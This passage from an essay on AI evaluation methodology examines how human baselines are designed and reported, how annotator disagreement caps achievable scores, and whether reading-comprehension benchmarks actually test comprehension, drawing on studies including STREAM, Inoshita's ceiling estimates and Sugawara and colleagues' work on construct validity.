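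Researchers have found the same problems in human baselines outside reading. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to recommend how to design, run and report a human baseline, and condensed their recommendations into a checklist. They applied it to 115 human baselines used to evaluate large general-purpose models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm claims about differences between people and machines. The checklist is also meant for researchers planning a baseline. It would help most at that stage, because details such as time limits and pay rates can't be recovered later if nobody recorded them.

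*HumanVQA* found that reports on image-and-text benchmarks also left out details other than time limits. Its audit looked for 14 details in each report, including the number of participants, how the researchers recruited them and what the participants saw on screen. All but two of the reports with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only one gave the screen resolution.

Some rules already exist for reports by AI companies. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. If a company compares its model with people, the standard asks for three things:

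1. who the people were and how the company recruited them;
2. their scores, with any differences between their test and the model's;
3. how the company got them to perform, which includes matters such as time and incentives.

A company that has no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only what companies disclose, so a badly designed baseline could fully meet it, though readers could at least see the flaws.

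The second item would have helped most in the reading cases. The 2016 SQuAD paper describes its workers and their pay in detail, but it doesn't mention the missing reference answer.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three company reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which was published later. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so typical reports would probably have done worse. At least one of the three met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full. For a virology test that all three companies had used in some form, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores for comparison, but Google DeepMind did not. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results.

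Reed and colleagues then added human expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. But Reed and colleagues note that the experts took a harder version of the virology test, which required finding every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one. So even in a comparison meant to show the value of human baselines, part of the gap on one test came from how it was marked.

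### Scores above the ceiling

When people supply the answer key, their disagreements limit how well any system can score. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) proposes treating a score above this limit as a warning that something has gone wrong, never as evidence of superhuman ability. The paper covers labels for emotion, offensiveness and irony, but the reasoning applies to any test marked against people's answers.

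Suppose 70% of people would give a text label A and 30% label B, and a system's answer is marked against the label of one person chosen at random. The best strategy is always to answer A, which is wrong 30% of the time. In general, the smallest possible error on an item is

error floor = 1 − share of people who give the most common label

and the floor for the whole test is the average over its items. Dividing it by a system's actual error gives the share of that error that no system could remove.

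A typical item has only about three labels, so simple estimates of the floor are too low. If the true split on an item is 70 to 30, three people all agree 37% of the time, which makes the item look perfectly clear. The other 63% of the time they split two to one, which suggests a floor of a third. The average estimate is 0.63 × 1/3 = 0.21, well below the true 0.30. Simple estimates make a test look clearer than it is and overstate the room for improvement.

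Inoshita's method tries to correct this in several steps:

1. Divide each item's annotators into two groups. One group's labels serve only to estimate the floor, and the other group's only to mark the system. If the same labels did both jobs, the estimated floor would adapt to their accidental quirks.
2. Estimate the floor in several ways, some of which borrow information from the patterns of agreement across all items.
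3. Allow for annotators who sometimes choose a label carelessly, since their slips make an item look more ambiguous than it is.
4. Accept a claim only if it holds at the most cautious end of the range of estimates.

On GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels, a standard classifier was wrong 38.8% of the time. Estimates of how much of that error was unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator, so the same classifier could look far from its limit or slightly past it. The cautious test supported only the claim that at least about a third of the error was unavoidable. Under Inoshita's rule, a figure clearly above 100% is a sign of a badly estimated limit, leaked labels, or a mismatch between how the limit and the system were marked.

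The rule is sound for predicting labels. If the floor is right, a system can stay below it only through luck or a leak.

But the rule could hide a real lead in two ways. If the estimated floor is too high, a genuine improvement will trigger the warning, and researchers may dismiss it. The range on GoEmotions is wide enough to make this a practical worry. The second way is worse because it triggers no warning. When most annotators share a mistake, a better reader loses points for giving the right answer, so its lead looks like error. This happened on Natural Questions when a system found an answer that every annotator had overlooked.

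The rule is also of little use for comparing a system with one person, since a system that always gives the label people choose most often for each item can beat a typical individual and still only reach the ceiling. When the answer key doesn't come from people's labels, as with RACE's exam questions, disagreement among people doesn't limit a system's score, and the system can outscore any number of readers by being right more often.

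### Whether the questions require comprehension

A correct ceiling and a fair human baseline still leave open what the questions test. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, approached this through the psychology of reading. In an influential model from that field, readers build up three representations of a text:

- The surface structure consists of the words, phrases and grammar.
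- The textbase is the set of statements in the text and the local links between them.
- The situation model is a coherent picture of what is going on, which also draws on the reader's background knowledge.

They illustrate the levels with a story about a princess who climbs out of a tower while her mother sleeps, wanders off and reaches a forest. Asking who climbed out tests the surface structure. Asking where she went after escaping should test the textbase, since the reader has to connect "she" with the princess and climbing out with escaping. But a reader could get the answer by looking for the only place that fits. Asking what would have happened if her mother had been awake requires the situation model, because the answer isn't in the text. Sugawara and colleagues thought most existing datasets did not test this level well.

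They borrowed a standard from psychological testing called construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. They considered it most important that a question be answerable only by the process it is supposed to test. Earlier studies they cite give reason to doubt that SQuAD meets this condition. More than 90% of its questions needed only one sentence of the passage, and systems trained on it often kept the same answer when part of the question was missing. They concluded that human-level accuracy can't prove that a system comprehends what it reads.

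One of their remedies is to remove the feature that a question is meant to test and see whether people can still answer it. If people can answer after every pronoun is replaced with a meaningless word, the question doesn't test pronouns. This check takes little effort and could improve many benchmarks, but it covers only human shortcuts. A system may have others, including memory of the text, so researchers would need to run the check on it too. Sugawara and colleagues also admit that it is hard to separate a shortcut from useful knowledge. For example, knowing that princesses in stories often flee to forests might count as either.

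When a system outscores people on questions that can be answered from a single sentence, the gap shows that it is better at finding and marking the expected words. That advantage can be useful, but it would be evidence of better comprehension only if the questions also required connecting events or imagining alternatives, and if careful people had the same chance to answer them.

A gap of zero is the easiest to read too much into, because equal totals can come from different abilities, as they did when XLNet tied with practised readers on SQuAD. A tie may also mean that the test can no longer measure a difference. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that saturated benchmarks often stop distinguishing the best models before those models have mastered the task, because the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the differences between them. The same can happen between a system and people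 when both score near the maximum.

A negative gap can also come from a marking rule that rejects correct answers, as exact match did when scoring InstructGPT, rather than from poor comprehension. The evidence for poor comprehension is stronger when a system does worst on the questions that require connecting the most information, as commercial models did on the NoCha pairs that depend on the whole book.
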